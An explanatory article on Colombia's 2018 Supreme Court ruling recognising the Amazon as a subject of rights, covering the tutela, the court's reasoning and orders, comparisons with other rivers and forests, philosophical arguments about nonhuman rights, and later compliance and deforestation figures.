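# The Colombian Amazon as a subject of rights: the 2018 Supreme Court ruling and arguments about personhood for nonhumans

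## What did Colombia's Supreme Court decide in 2018, and why?

On 5 April 2018, the Civil Cassation Chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court ruled in decision STC4360-2018 that the state's failure to control deforestation in the Colombian Amazon had violated the rights of the 25 children and young adults who sued. The judges ordered the presidency, two ministries, the region's municipalities and three environmental agencies to draw up plans to counter deforestation. They also recognised the Colombian Amazon as a "subject of rights", which the plaintiffs had not requested.

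The plaintiffs brought a *tutela*, a court action under article 86 of Colombia's 1991 constitution. A tutela lets anyone, of any age, ask a judge for immediate protection of fundamental rights that a public authority is violating or threatening. The process is fast. In this case, the final ruling came nine weeks after the order admitting the claim, including an appeal.

A subject of rights (*sujeto de derechos*) is an entity that the law treats as holding rights of its own. A field is normally an object of rights, which somebody owns and may use or sell. A legal person, such as a company, is an entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, and often to own property, sign contracts and sue. "Subject of rights" and "legal person" overlap, and writers in English often treat them as the same, but the court applied only "subject of rights" to the forest. It gave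 the Amazon no duties or property, and it did not explain how the forest might go to court.

### The lawsuit

The plaintiffs were between 7 and 25 years old and lived in cities, not in the forest. *STC4360-2018* (Corte Suprema de Justicia [Supreme Court], 2018) records that they described themselves as part of the generation that would live with climate change. Using an average life expectancy of 78 years, they calculated that their adult lives would fall between 2041 and 2070 and their old age after that. They compared those dates with official forecasts that Colombia would be 1.6 °C and then 2.14 °C warmer. They connected the forest to their cities mainly through water, because clearing the Amazon disturbs the rain cycle that feeds the *páramos*, the high wet grasslands that supply those cities with water. Clearing the forest also releases carbon stored in the trees.

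The government had promised, in connection with the Paris Agreement and in its own development plan, to bring net deforestation in the Colombian Amazon to zero by 2020, but forest losses were rising. The plaintiffs partly blamed the peace process. They said the FARC guerrillas had kept large areas of forest standing by occupying them, and settlers moved in when the conflict ended.

The director of Dejusticia, a Colombian research and litigation centre, represented the plaintiffs, according to the court's statement on the day of the ruling (Corte Suprema de Justicia, 2018). The case came to involve 27 public bodies. The presidency asked to be dropped from the case, and the agriculture ministry said it had no power over the matter. The plaintiffs had support from the environmental branch of the Procuraduría (the state watchdog over public officials), several universities, six Indigenous associations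 and the American climate scientist James Hansen.

The plaintiffs asked for six orders:

1. The presidency and the ministries should present a plan within six months to cut Amazon deforestation to zero by 2020.
2. The president should draw up an "intergenerational agreement" with the plaintiffs on deforestation, emissions and adaptation to climate change.
3. Amazon municipalities should add deforestation and climate measures to their land-use plans.
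4. The main activities driving deforestation should stop until the national plan existed.
5. The public prosecutor should investigate the illegal activities behind the clearing.
6. The national parks agency should check whether its parks had enough money to police themselves.

Nothing on the list concerns rights for the forest. Pelizzon (2020), in *An Intergenerational Ecological Jurisprudence*, confirms that the plaintiffs had not explicitly asked the court to declare the Amazon a legal subject, and considers the court's decision to do so anyway the most important feature of the ruling.

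### Why the court allowed a tutela

A tutela protects individual rights, so it is ordinarily the wrong procedure for environmental damage. Article 88 of the constitution provides a separate procedure, the popular action, for collective rights such as the right to a healthy environment. A chamber of the Bogotá superior court dismissed the claim for that reason on 12 February 2018. It held that a popular action could protect both the environment and the plaintiffs' own rights, that the matter's urgency did not change this, and that the plaintiffs had not proved irreparable harm.

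On appeal the Supreme Court started from the same general rule and turned to the exception. Colombian judges accept a tutela over a collective harm on four conditions:

- The damage to the collective right must also bring about a violation of an individual one.
- The person suing must be the person affected.
- The violation or threat must be real and not hypothetical.
- The judge's order must aim above all at restoring the individual rights, even if it protects the collective ones along the way.

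The court focused mostly on the first condition. It reasoned that life, health, subsistence, freedom and dignity all depend on the ecosystem, so damage to the ecosystem is damage to them. It treated the second condition as a question about children. Twelve of the plaintiffs were minors. The court held that they could sue without their parents because they were defending their own rights rather than representing a third party, so nobody in the case was suing on the forest's behalf.

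The court did not send the plaintiffs to the remaining option, a popular action, because it considered the measures urgent. It also reasoned that the line between the two procedures is hard to draw in practice, so fundamental rights should prevail in case of doubt.

Cabezas (2018), then a law student at Bogotá's Universidad Externado, disputed this reasoning in *Un nuevo reto para la Administración*. He pointed out that judges in a popular action can also order urgent interim measures, and that the court never showed why those would be inadequate. He compared the case with one the same chamber decided in June 2016, after an oil spill. The claimants in that case had already lost their drinking water and could document the damage to their health, whereas the Amazon plaintiffs feared harm decades away. Cabezas also noted that all the court's orders concern public policy and none directly protects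 any of the 25 plaintiffs.

The fourth condition makes that last point hard to answer. The best reply is probably that no order could have restored these plaintiffs' rights separately from everyone else's, since slowing the country's warming for the 25 of them would slow it for everyone. But the popular action seems to be meant for exactly that kind of harm.

### From lost trees to violated rights

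To find that the plaintiffs' rights had been violated, the court had to show that deforestation was getting worse, that it would hurt the plaintiffs, and that the state was at fault.

The court relied on the environment ministry's figures for the trend. It found that deforestation in the Amazon region had risen by 44% in a year, from 56,952 hectares in 2015 to 70,074 in 2016, but that is an increase of 23%. The 44% was the national increase, from a ministry report quoted by the plaintiffs that put losses across Colombia at 178,597 hectares in 2016. The court mistakenly applied this percentage to the Amazon, and its press statement repeated the error. The court's argument still holds, since a 23% rise is also a sharp move away from zero deforestation.

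The court listed the causes of deforestation as land grabbing (60–65% of the clearing), illicit crops (20–22%) and illegal mining (7–8%), followed by infrastructure, industrial farming and illegal logging. It then applied three principles of environmental law to the facts.

The first was precaution, the idea that authorities should act against a grave danger before every detail is certain. Here the court cited projections from IDEAM, the state's institute for weather and environmental studies, of 0.7 to 1.1 °C of warming in 2011–2040 and up to 2.7 °C by the end of the century. It expected heavier rain and polluted runoff in some regions and long droughts in others. It also expected the forest to lose its connection with the Andes, which would endanger the species that live along that corridor.

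The court's reasoning in this passage is weak because it wrote as if emissions from clearing the Amazon would themselves produce the predicted warming. Its footnotes cite general climate scenarios for Colombia, and the plaintiffs had presented their own forecasts as general scenarios too. Colombian deforestation contributes to global warming, but reducing it to zero would not have prevented the predicted warming. The effects on rainfall and water supply are more local, so they connect this forest to these plaintiffs more closely.

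The court found an "obvious" breach of fairness between generations unless people now alive cut deforestation to zero, because the plaintiffs and those born after them would live through the hotter decades. It also held that the principle of solidarity required the Colombian state to stop the causes of the emissions, for the sake of the plaintiffs, the people of the Amazon on both sides of the border, and the rest of the globe, "including ecosystems and living beings" in Dejusticia's English translation of the Supreme Court of Colombia's *STC4360-2018* (2018).

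The court faulted the regional environmental agencies for not monitoring or punishing the clearing. Four national parks (Sierra de la Macarena, Nukak, Tinigua and La Paya) were among the ten with the most deforestation alerts in 2017. The court also faulted the Amazon departments (the equivalent of provinces) and 18 municipalities by name.

### The neighbour, the unborn and the forest

The reasoning described so far concerns human beings and their rights. The court pointed beyond them in an earlier, more philosophical part of the decision, where it blamed the crisis on an "anthropocentric and selfish model" of development.

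In paragraph 5.2 the judges argued that fundamental rights protect each person and also "the other". In this they included everyone else on the planet, "other animal and plant species", and people not yet born, who they said deserve the same environmental conditions as people have today.

In paragraph 5.3, the court gave two foundations for the environmental rights of future generations. The first is solidarity within the human species. The court reasoned that natural goods belong to everyone, including people not yet born, and that present consumption could leave too little for them. The second is the intrinsic value of nature, which matters in itself and not only for its uses. The court called its outlook "ecocentric-anthropic", meaning that it places human beings on the same level as the ecosystem around them.

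The court's argument for nature's intrinsic value is less radical than the term suggests, since it starts from human self-respect. The court reasoned that human beings are part of nature, so self-respect requires respect for the part of oneself that nature makes up, and that future generations will belong to that part too. It concluded that people now alive owe future generations a duty of restraint, which limits their freedom of action. Up to paragraph 5.3, the reasoning points to a ruling about the rights of future generations.

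The court first addressed the forest's own rights in paragraph 12 of the ruling. There it said it was following the Constitutional Court, a separate body with the last word on constitutional rights, which in 2016 had declared the Atrato River a subject of rights (ruling T-622). It quoted nearly two pages of that decision, in which the Constitutional Court called nature a living entity made up of many other forms of life, deserving protection for its own sake and not merely for its usefulness, and argued that justice must extend beyond humans. The Supreme Court added almost nothing to this and did not discuss how a forest spread over several departments differs from a river. The Spanish sentence that introduces the quotation has no main verb, so it is unclear exactly how the judges meant to apply the thesis they were following.

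In one sentence at the start of paragraph 14, the judges recognised the Colombian Amazon as a subject of rights, entitled to "protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration" by the state and its territorial bodies. They cited the need to protect an ecosystem "vital for our global future" and the Constitutional Court's similar recognition of the Atrato.

### What the court ordered

The court reversed the February dismissal and set deadlines running from the day the authorities received notice:

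- **Within 48 hours:** the defendants had to step up their existing action against deforestation and file urgent complaints with the competent authorities.
- **Within four months:** the presidency and the environment and agriculture ministries had to produce a short-, medium- and long-term plan to counteract the deforestation rate, with the participation of the plaintiffs and affected communities.
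- **Within five months:** the same three had to draw up an "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon", with measures to bring deforestation and greenhouse gas emissions to zero.
- **Within five months:** every municipality in the Colombian Amazon had to update its land-use plan and include a plan for zero deforestation.
- **Within five months:** the three regional environmental agencies (Corpoamazonia, CDA and Cormacarena) had to plan police, judicial or administrative measures against the clearing.

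The court therefore granted the substance of the plaintiffs' first three requests and set a shorter deadline for the national plan than they had proposed. It did not grant their requests for a halt to the activities driving deforestation, a criminal investigation or a review of park budgets. The orders set no target year for zero net deforestation. Pelizzon writes that the court ordered it by 2020, but in the decision that date is part of the government's existing promise and the plaintiffs' first request.

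Colombian judgments end with an operative part, headed *resuelve* ("resolves"), which contains the court's orders. In this ruling, it repeats the orders of paragraph 14 almost word for word but omits the recognition of the Amazon as a subject of rights. The judges also did not name a guardian, a person or body to legally represent the forest, although the Atrato ruling, their model, had provided for one.

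The vote was four to three. Luis Armando Tolosa Villabona wrote the decision, and Aroldo Wilson Quiroz Monsalvo, Margarita Cabello Blanco and Octavio Augusto Tejeiro Duque joined him. Álvaro Fernando García Restrepo, Luis Alonso Rico Puerta and Ariel Salazar Ramírez dissented. The decision marks their dissents beside their signatures but gives no reasons, so it is unclear from the decision whether they objected to the use of a tutela, to the orders, to rights for a forest, or to some combination of these.

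### How much weight paragraph 14 carries

Precedent is the authority of a past decision over later ones. Colombian lawyers, like lawyers elsewhere, distinguish the reasons essential to a decision (*ratio decidendi*), which can bind judges in similar cases, from remarks made in passing (*obiter dicta*), which can only persuade them. A higher court's rulings are "vertical" precedent, while a court's own earlier rulings are "horizontal" precedent, which it should follow or give reasons for departing from. In *Salvamento de voto*, Hernández Roa (2020), a Bogotá judge dissenting in an unrelated case, discussed her own chamber's horizontal precedent and took the governing account from SU-354, a 2017 Constitutional Court ruling.

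Tutela rulings generally bind only the parties, and under Colombia's 1996 statute on the administration of justice, other judges may treat their reasoning only as an aid. The Constitutional Court has established that the essential reasons in its own tutela rulings carry more force. The Amazon file went to that court for possible review, as happens with every tutela, but quoting the Constitutional Court did not give the Supreme Court's decision the same force.

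The limit matters less in practice than it seems, because the court found that deforestation affected the fundamental rights of all Colombians, and a national plan cannot benefit only 25 people. It is harder to say how a judge in a later case about the forest should treat paragraph 14.

One can read the recognition as a passing remark. The plaintiffs never requested it, and the operative part omits it. Cabezas observes that the forest's status was not directly at issue in the litigation. Most importantly, the court did not need the recognition, because paragraph 12 already grants protection on the ground that the authorities had breached the rights to water, air, health and a dignified life. Without the sentence about the Amazon, every order would still rest on the plaintiffs' own rights. The philosopher Danny Marrero examines this sort of necessity in his article *Is Attributing Rights to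 the Amazon a Necessary Condition for the Protection…*.

The opposite reading relies on the order of the court's sentences. Right after recognising the forest as a subject of rights, the court wrote "Consequently, we grant the relief", which on its face makes the recognition a ground of the orders. The rights it listed, to conservation and restoration, also match the purpose of the orders. Pelizzon reports that Tolosa later defended the recognition as an ethical responsibility towards posterity and spoke of a "Copernican revolution" in the idea of who can be a legal subject. The International Law Reports, a series that reprints important judgments, lists the Amazon's status among the issues in its entry for *Lozano Barragán and Others v. Presidency of the Republic of Colombia* (2021), which suggests that its editors also thought the matter significant.

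The first reading is better as a matter of strict doctrine. The recognition changes none of the orders, so it is hard to call it essential. "Consequently" can just as well refer to everything the court had found up to that point, and a judge's later explanation does not become part of the judgment.

Colombian institutions have taken the declaration of rights seriously. In 2019 the environment ministry put the phrase "Amazonía sujeto de derechos" on the cover of its guidance for carrying out the third order, *Lineamientos para la actualización de las determinantes ambientales* (Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible, 2019). In 2020 the Supreme Court's civil chamber declared the Isla de Salamanca park, a protected area on the Caribbean coast, a subject of rights in *STC3872-2020* (Corte Suprema de Justicia, 2020). Tejeiro Duque, one of the four in the 2018 majority, wrote that decision.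 The court's announcement of the ruling put the declaration of rights first and presented the grant of the tutela as its consequence. Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues (2025) studied nine Colombian rulings of this kind in *¿Por qué cuidar los recursos naturales?*.

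## What kind of legal status did the Amazon receive, compared with other rivers and forests?

The idea that a forest could hold legal rights entered modern legal scholarship in 1972, when the American law professor Christopher Stone published *Should Trees Have Standing?*. Standing is the right to bring a case to court, and people usually have it only if they have suffered harm themselves. *Can Personhood Protect the Environment?*, by Pain and Pepper, opens with Stone's proposal that "we give legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers" and the rest of the natural environment. Since a river cannot instruct a lawyer, Stone wanted guardians to act for natural objects, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs.

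Part of Stone's case was practical. Pollution may do a lot of damage in total to the many people along a river without harming any one of them enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, explains that treating the river as the injured party combines their interests in one claim.

In the same year, the US Supreme Court considered a suitable case. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, wanted to stop a Disney ski resort in California's Mineral King Valley, and lost because it had not shown harm to itself. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the law already treats companies and charitable foundations as persons by means of a fiction, and could do the same for valleys, rivers and forests. *Los derechos de la naturaleza en Colombia* (Ramírez Cleves, 2025) treats Stone's text and this dissent as the forerunners of the later recognitions. But no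 plaintiff has won a case in American courts by invoking nature's rights, according to *Rethinking Nature's Rights* by Bustos, a law professor who was one of the plaintiffs in the Amazon case.

### Four recognitions compared

| | Ecuador's nature | Atrato River | Whanganui River | Colombian Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source in law** | 2008 constitution, articles 71–74 | Constitutional Court ruling T-622 of 2016 | Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 | Supreme Court ruling STC4360-2018 |
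| **Status** | Subject of the rights listed in the constitution | Subject of rights | Legal person | Subject of rights |
| **Rights** | Respect for its existence; maintenance and regeneration of its natural cycles and functions; restoration | Protection, conservation, maintenance, restoration | All the rights and powers of a legal person | Protection, conservation, maintenance, restoration |
| **Who may speak for it** | Any person, community, people or nation | Guardians from the government and the river communities | Two guardians, one for the state and one for Māori | Nobody named |
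| **Who owes the duties** | Mainly the state | The state and the ethnic communities | Others generally, as with any legal person | The state and its territorial bodies |

Ecuador gave nature's rights the strongest legal source, a constitution, which more than 60% of voters approved in 2008. Article 71 lets anyone call on the authorities to enforce those rights, which largely removes the problem of standing. In 2011 two landowners sued over a road project that had dumped rubble in the Vilcabamba River, flooding their land. The provincial court of Loja found that the project had violated the river's rights and gave the provincial government 30 days to present a plan for repairing the damage. It also ordered a public apology for starting the road without an environmental licence. The plaintiffs went back to court in 2018, complaining that the authorities had not complied.

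The Vilcabamba plaintiffs had property to protect, so an ordinary claim might also have worked for them. Los Cedros is a better example of nature's rights deciding a case. It is a cloud forest reserve in the western Andes where mining companies held a copper and gold concession. Provincial judges ruled for the forest in 2019, and Ecuador's Constitutional Court did so on 10 November 2021. Moreira Mendonça and Martin (2026), in *Nature as a Rights-Holder?*, write that the judgment made nature's rights more than symbolic and put biodiversity ahead of extraction.

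Ecuador's record is otherwise mixed. Bustos counts more than 70 cases, with varying success, and notes that governments have kept promoting mining and oil. But a hostile government cannot easily remove nature's rights from the constitution. In 2025 the government asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution. Environmentalists feared it would drop those rights, but voters rejected the proposal.

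The Whanganui River has the fullest status of the four. New Zealand's Parliament passed an Act making it a legal person with rights, powers, duties and liabilities, so its guardians, who hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, can make contracts and go to court in its name. The Act followed negotiations over historical wrongs against the Māori of the river, and gave legal force to the agreements they reached with the government in 2012 and 2014. These Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the Act recognises the river and its tributaries as one indivisible entity. It does not give Māori ownership of the water, which Ramírez Cleves considers a serious ambiguity.

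New Zealand had already done something similar for Te Urewera, the forested homeland of the Tūhoe, a Māori people. A 2014 Act made the area a legal entity with the powers and liabilities of a legal person and appointed a board to represent it. Te Urewera is a closer parallel to the Amazon than any river because it is a large forest with its own legal status.

Colombia's Constitutional Court drew on New Zealand's example in the Atrato ruling of November 2016, a few months before the Whanganui Act became law. The case came from Chocó, Colombia's poorest region, where about 97% of people are Indigenous or of African descent. Residents had brought a tutela over illegal mining, which was poisoning the river with mercury. The court found that the state had violated their rights to life, health, water, food, a healthy environment, culture and territory. It based much of its reasoning on "biocultural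 rights", the collective rights of communities to look after the land and water their culture is tied to. It recognised the river, its basin and its tributaries as a subject of rights, and ordered the government and the communities to appoint one guardian each. It also created a wider commission of guardians and a panel of experts to oversee its orders, which included cleaning up the river and studying the mercury's effects on people's health.

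In 2018 the Supreme Court gave the Amazon the same four entitlements as the Atrato River, but left out the arrangements that had made them usable. It named no guardian and did not mention biocultural rights. Under the Atrato ruling, ethnic communities share the duty to protect the river with the state, whereas the duty to protect the Amazon falls on public authorities alone. The judges also did not discuss Indigenous land, although Bustos notes that Indigenous territories cover more than half of the Colombian Amazon. Only the Atrato ruling created a guardianship model linked to biocultural rights, although Moreira Mendonça and Martin attribute such models to both Colombian rulings.

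The Amazon therefore has the weakest status of the four. The court seems to have had reason to design a larger body to represent it, rather than appoint nobody, because a region of this size, with many peoples and municipalities, is arguably harder to represent than a river.

A status that judges create is also easier for other judges to undo. On 20 March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, in northern India, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be living entities with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. The court cited the threat from pollution and climate change and the rivers' sacred character. It treated the rivers as minors and made state officials their guardians. According to Ramírez Cleves, the guardians appealed instead of carrying out the order, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling while it considered a final decision. Bustos describes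 the ruling as overturned, as does Iglesias Vázquez (2026) in *La naturaleza como sujeto de derechos en la Opinión Consultiva OC-32/25*, but the declaration has no effect on either account.

India's highest court stopped the Ganges ruling. The Amazon ruling is less likely to be stopped this way, because Colombia's Constitutional Court itself began the line of cases recognizing parts of nature as subjects of rights.

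### Where the doctrine stands now

Bustos lists 15 Colombian decisions between 2016 and 2025 that recognise ecosystems as subjects of rights, most of them by lower courts. In the latest, an administrative tribunal recognised the Santurbán páramo in 2025. Some of these courts gave the status more substance than the Supreme Court had. The administrative court of Boyacá cited both the Atrato and Amazon rulings when it recognised the Pisba páramo in 2018, and explained that the recognition needed no further legislation to take effect. In 2019 Medellín's superior court followed the Atrato model in giving the Cauca River both guardians and an expert panel.

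Restrepo and colleagues found that the reasoning in the nine rulings they studied is still partly human-centred, with protecting nature seen as the best way to preserve communities and future generations.

Colombia's constitution still contains no rights of nature, although legislators have proposed adding them to article 79. Congress has instead passed laws recognising particular rivers, the Ranchería in 2024 and the Aburrá in 2025. The Aburrá law provides for yearly funding and a committee to act as the river's legal representative.

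The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal that deals with crimes from Colombia's armed conflict, has given some places a different status by recognising them as victims. It recognised the territory of the Awá people in 2019, the Cauca River in 2023, and the Magdalena River and the Montes de María region in 2025.

The largest recent development came from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, the region's main human rights treaty. Colombia and Chile had asked the court to explain what states owe people in the climate emergency. In its answer of 29 May 2025, known by its Spanish number OC-32/25, it became the first international court to recognise nature as a subject of rights. The official summary of *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) describes this recognition as strengthening the long-term protection of ecosystems. States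 must take active measures to protect, restore and regenerate them, using the best available science and Indigenous knowledge.

Scholars disagree about how much the court decided. Verfassungsblog's *The Bloom of Nature's Rights* (2025) presents the opinion as a paradigm shift and as urging states to bring nature's legal personality into their own law. It argues that the court had been moving this way for years. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the judges had already held that the right to a healthy environment protects forests, rivers and seas "as legal interests in themselves", even without proof of a risk to anyone.

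Iglesias Vázquez thinks the Inter-American Court left the matter open on purpose. The judges called the recognition of nature a "normative development", which she reads as describing a trend, not creating a right under the convention. The convention defines a person as a human being, and the court did not change that definition. It also did not give a definite list of nature's rights or a way to enforce them. This part of the opinion passed by four votes to three, and the dissenters included the Colombian judge, Humberto Sierra Porto (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025).

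Her reading fits the text better. The court gave states clear duties towards ecosystems, but a duty to restore a forest does not by itself give the forest standing. Moreira Mendonça and Martin point out that the court had limited victim status to humans in 2016, with narrow exceptions for Indigenous and tribal communities and trade unions, and that it did not explain in OC-32/25 how the two opinions fit together. In her dissent, Judge Nancy Hernández López argued that extending standing beyond humans would require states to amend the treaty. Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg objected that nature cannot choose its representative. Without criteria for who may speak for nature, people could use its name to advance their own agendas.

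Moreira Mendonça and Martin suggest getting around the problem by having human victims bring the case and the court order remedies that benefit nature. Colombia's Supreme Court had already done much the same in the Amazon case.

### Can something without experiences hold rights?

A philosophical difficulty underlies the procedural one. A guardian normally acts for somebody, such as a child, who will be better or worse off as a result. A forest contains creatures that feel, but there is no evidence that the forest itself feels anything. Many lawyers consider this irrelevant because they think the law can make anything a legal person. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, calls this the "anything-goes" approach and argues that it is mistaken.

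One argument for that approach is that a river has rights if a parliament or court declares that it does. Kurki answers with an invented example in which a corrupt elite registers the "Great Spaghetti Monster" as a legal person, declares it a god that deserves public money, and appoints itself to speak for it. A judge may have to reason as if the monster existed to work out what the law requires, but a scholar explaining the arrangement should not conclude that there is a monster with rights. Kurki accepts that declarations of rivers' rights are valid law with real consequences, but he asks who holds the rights they create.

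Another argument is that if the law can give rights to something as intangible as a corporation, it can give them to a river. Kurki replies that "corporation" can mean either a bundle of rights and duties, which he calls a "legal platform", or the organised group of people who hold them. The group can hold rights, since people can act together and have interests in common, but the bundle can't, because it consists of those very rights. Neither meaning gives any reason to think that a river could hold rights.

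He then separates two ways of being a legal person. An adult is an active legal person, who can make contracts and answer for harm. A river plainly cannot be one, since it makes no sense to ask whether it meant to flood. An infant is a passive legal person, who can own property and sue through a representative. This is the promising model for nature and the one that guardianship relies on. Kurki rejects it in three steps:

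1. A passive legal person must be able to hold claim-rights, which are rights matched by duties that others owe to the holder.
2. Only something with a stake in how its life goes, and which others can therefore wrong, can hold a claim-right.
3. Only sentient beings, those with experiences, have such a stake.

The argument rests on the interest theory of rights, which holds that a right protects some interest of its holder. For example, a guardian who embezzles an infant's money wrongs the infant. Kurki, drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, compares the way drought is bad for a plant to the way a lack of fuel is bad for a car. Drought impairs the plant's functioning, but there is no point of view from which things have got worse. He also warns against counting everything that maintains itself as having interests, because flames and hurricanes might then qualify.

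The third step is the most open to objection. Permanently comatose people have no experiences, yet most of us are sure that they have rights. Kurki admits that such cases are extremely difficult and that his theory may imply that these people have no rights. Anyone who rejects that implication has a reason to doubt that sentience is strictly necessary. This doesn't show that forests qualify, however, because our concern for a comatose person may depend on the life they had or on their being human.

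His theory also makes an exception for groups, which can hold rights because they consist of sentient beings. He uses this exception to reinterpret the Whanganui arrangement, with the guardians managing a legal platform on behalf of all the sentient beings that depend on the river. The same reading would suit the Amazon, where the people and the many animals would hold the rights instead of the forest.

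The Colombian courts reply that nature has intrinsic value, which Kurki can accept. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he distinguishes intrinsic value from ultimate value. A work of art can have intrinsic value, apart from anything it leads to, even if that value depends on the beings who appreciate it. The same might be true of a forest.

Defenders of nature's rights could answer that an ecosystem can be healthy or degraded whatever anyone thinks of it, and that this gives the law a sufficient standard. A court that orders restoration already assumes such a standard. But it is not obvious which earlier condition of a forest is the proper one, and Bustos cites the objection that any baseline depends on what human observers recorded at a particular time. A standard of health can also guide the care of a forest without establishing that we owe that care to the forest itself. Nature's intrinsic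 value is a good reason for strict duties to protect it, but a weaker reason to say that it holds the corresponding rights.

Indigenous law challenges the argument's starting premise that a river is a thing without a point of view, separate from the people beside it. To the Māori of the Whanganui, the river is a living relative and part of the same body as the people, a view they express in the saying "I am the river, and the river is me". An Indigenous leader quoted by Bustos wants the law to recognise the "beings of the forest as persons, not objects or resources".

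Kurki responds that one can respect a worldview without adopting it, and that calling a river a person may be a worthwhile legal fiction. That is reasonable for a scholar deciding what to believe, but it describes the Whanganui Act less well. The Act came from a negotiation between two peoples with different laws, and nothing in such a settlement makes only one side's idea of a person the real one.

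This defence is strongest where the people concerned shaped the recognition, as they did for the Whanganui and, to a lesser degree, the Atrato. It is much weaker for the Amazon ruling, which began with plaintiffs from the cities and did not draw on the law of the peoples who live in the forest. The argument for the Amazon's rights therefore has to rest mainly on the forest's intrinsic value, or on the interests of the people and animals that depend on it.

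## What has the ruling changed for the forest?

Eight years after the ruling, the authorities have carried out only part of what the Supreme Court ordered. In 2025, clearing in the Colombian Amazon was 46% below its 2017 peak but still 11% above its 2016 level. The ruling is not the only plausible cause of the decline since 2017.

Richardson and Bustos (2023), in *Implementing Nature's Rights in Colombia*, followed the first four years of the Amazon ruling alongside the Atrato ruling. They read government documents and records of the follow-up hearings, and interviewed lawyers, judges and officials. The article discloses that Bustos was a plaintiff, so she was assessing how the state had treated her own case. They could not reach the plaintiff groups living in the affected territories, and their evidence comes mostly from the people who ran or supervised the process.

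### Compliance with the four main orders

The Tribunal Superior de Bogotá, which had dismissed the claim in February 2018, was responsible for supervising compliance. Dejusticia complained of non-compliance in April 2019, and the tribunal held ten days of public hearings that October and November, more than a year after the deadlines. Some agencies did not attend, and many sent officials who had no responsibility for the orders. Others said that they lacked the expertise or that deforestation was not their job. According to Richardson and Bustos, the tribunal rejected these excuses and concluded that nobody had taken concrete action to comply.

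By the time of the hearings, the environment ministry had created deforestation alerts for the national plan but had not released them. The Procuraduría had already complained in April 2019 that the state's many initiatives for the Amazon were slow, fragmented and far too small for the problem. A law passed that year created a national council against deforestation, Conaldef, to coordinate the state's response.

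In a July 2026 press release, *Tribunal admite demanda contra diez entidades del Estado por presunto incumplimiento*, the rule-of-law foundation FEDe. Colombia announced that an administrative court had agreed to hear its lawsuit accusing ten state bodies of neglecting the council's legal duties. Agreeing to hear the case does not mean that the court accepts the allegation.

The intergenerational pact progressed no faster. In 2019 the government told the tribunal that an existing Amazon working group was handling it. A draft was circulating, but officials had not involved the plaintiffs, who had tried to contact the ministry and had held their own pact meeting with local communities. The president's office later asked the plaintiffs, Indigenous peoples, Afro-Colombians and *campesinos* (peasant farmers) to help design the process for taking part.

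The municipalities had not updated their land-use plans by the time of the hearings, where the regional environmental agencies said they lacked the resources to make progress. In December 2020 the tribunal again found too little progress. It created a technical committee of the responsible bodies and a second committee, with outside experts, to monitor them. In October 2021 it held the region's mayors in contempt and threatened sanctions unless they proved they had drawn up their climate plans. Richardson and Bustos knew of no sanctions when they finished their study in 2022.

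In March 2026, Paulo Ilich Bacca and Luisa Fernanda Bacca wrote in Mongabay, an environmental news site, that only nine of the 61 Amazonian municipalities had updated their land-use plans and that the pact remained largely unfulfilled. They reported significant compliance with one of the four main orders, presumably the one for either the national plan or the agencies' plans. Paulo Bacca is a director at Dejusticia, which represented the plaintiffs, so this is one side's assessment and not a court's finding. The two writers also credit the ruling with drawing in more than 90 state agencies and prompting the creation of Conaldef.

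### Military operations against farmers

The state was quicker to use force. By late 2018, special units led by the public prosecutor were carrying out operations against deforestation that they claimed enforced the ruling. They arrested campesinos and destroyed their property. That November, the plaintiffs condemned the operations. They argued that many campesinos clear forest because they have no other way to make a living, and that the operations missed the people who profit most from the clearing.

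The Procuraduría called the arrests illegal in April 2019 and demanded corrections. Later that month President Iván Duque declared deforestation a matter of national security and called for the council that became Conaldef. The operations, known as the Artemisa campaign, continued, and in August 2021 Duque announced they would be permanent.

The agriculture ministry said at the 2019 hearings that anyone convicted of an environmental crime would lose access to land restitution through the National Land Agency. A representative of the plaintiffs objected that poor farmers clear forest because they lack alternatives, and that excluding them would leave the land in fewer hands.

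### Deforestation since 2016

The yearly figures up to 2024 come from Ideam's *Monitoreo de la superficie de bosque y la deforestación en Colombia* (2025). The 2025 figures, which the government released on 31 July 2026, come from a Reuters report by Cobb and Alexander (2026).

| Year | Colombian Amazon (hectares cleared) | All of Colombia (hectares cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69,781 | 177,764 |
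| 2017 | 144,019 | 219,552 |
| 2018 | 138,176 | 197,159 |
| 2019 | 98,256 | 158,894 |
| 2020 | 109,302 | 171,685 |
| 2021 | 112,899 | 174,103 |
| 2022 | 71,185 | 123,517 |
| 2023 | 44,274 | 79,256 |
| 2024 | 77,124 | 113,608 |
| 2025 | 77,805 | 119,483 |

The government had promised zero net deforestation by 2020, but the Amazon lost more than 109,000 hectares of forest that year. From 2019 to 2025 it lost about 591,000 hectares, equal to roughly 1.5% of the 38.8 million hectares of forest that remained there in 2024. Ideam now sets out a path to zero net deforestation in 2030, under which 33,000 hectares would still be cleared in the Amazon that year.

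The timing makes it hard to credit the ruling with the decline. Clearing peaked the year before the judgment and rose again between 2019 and 2021, while the tribunal was pressing the authorities to comply. It then fell by 61% over two years and rose by 74% the year after. The orders stayed the same throughout, and compliance did not rise and fall in this way, so something else must explain most of the change.

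Clearing doubled in 2017, and the FARC's withdrawal is the obvious explanation. The guerrillas had left behind illegal roads and airstrips, which made the forest easier to exploit. Other armed groups then limited what the state could do. In early 2020, according to reports cited by Richardson and Bustos, FARC dissidents ordered officials to leave at least ten Amazon parks within 48 hours.

The economic causes of deforestation have changed little since the court listed them. According to Ideam, the leading causes nationwide in 2024 were clearing for pasture to grab land, extensive cattle ranching and unplanned roads. Tinigua and Sierra de la Macarena, two of the parks the court singled out, were again among the worst affected.

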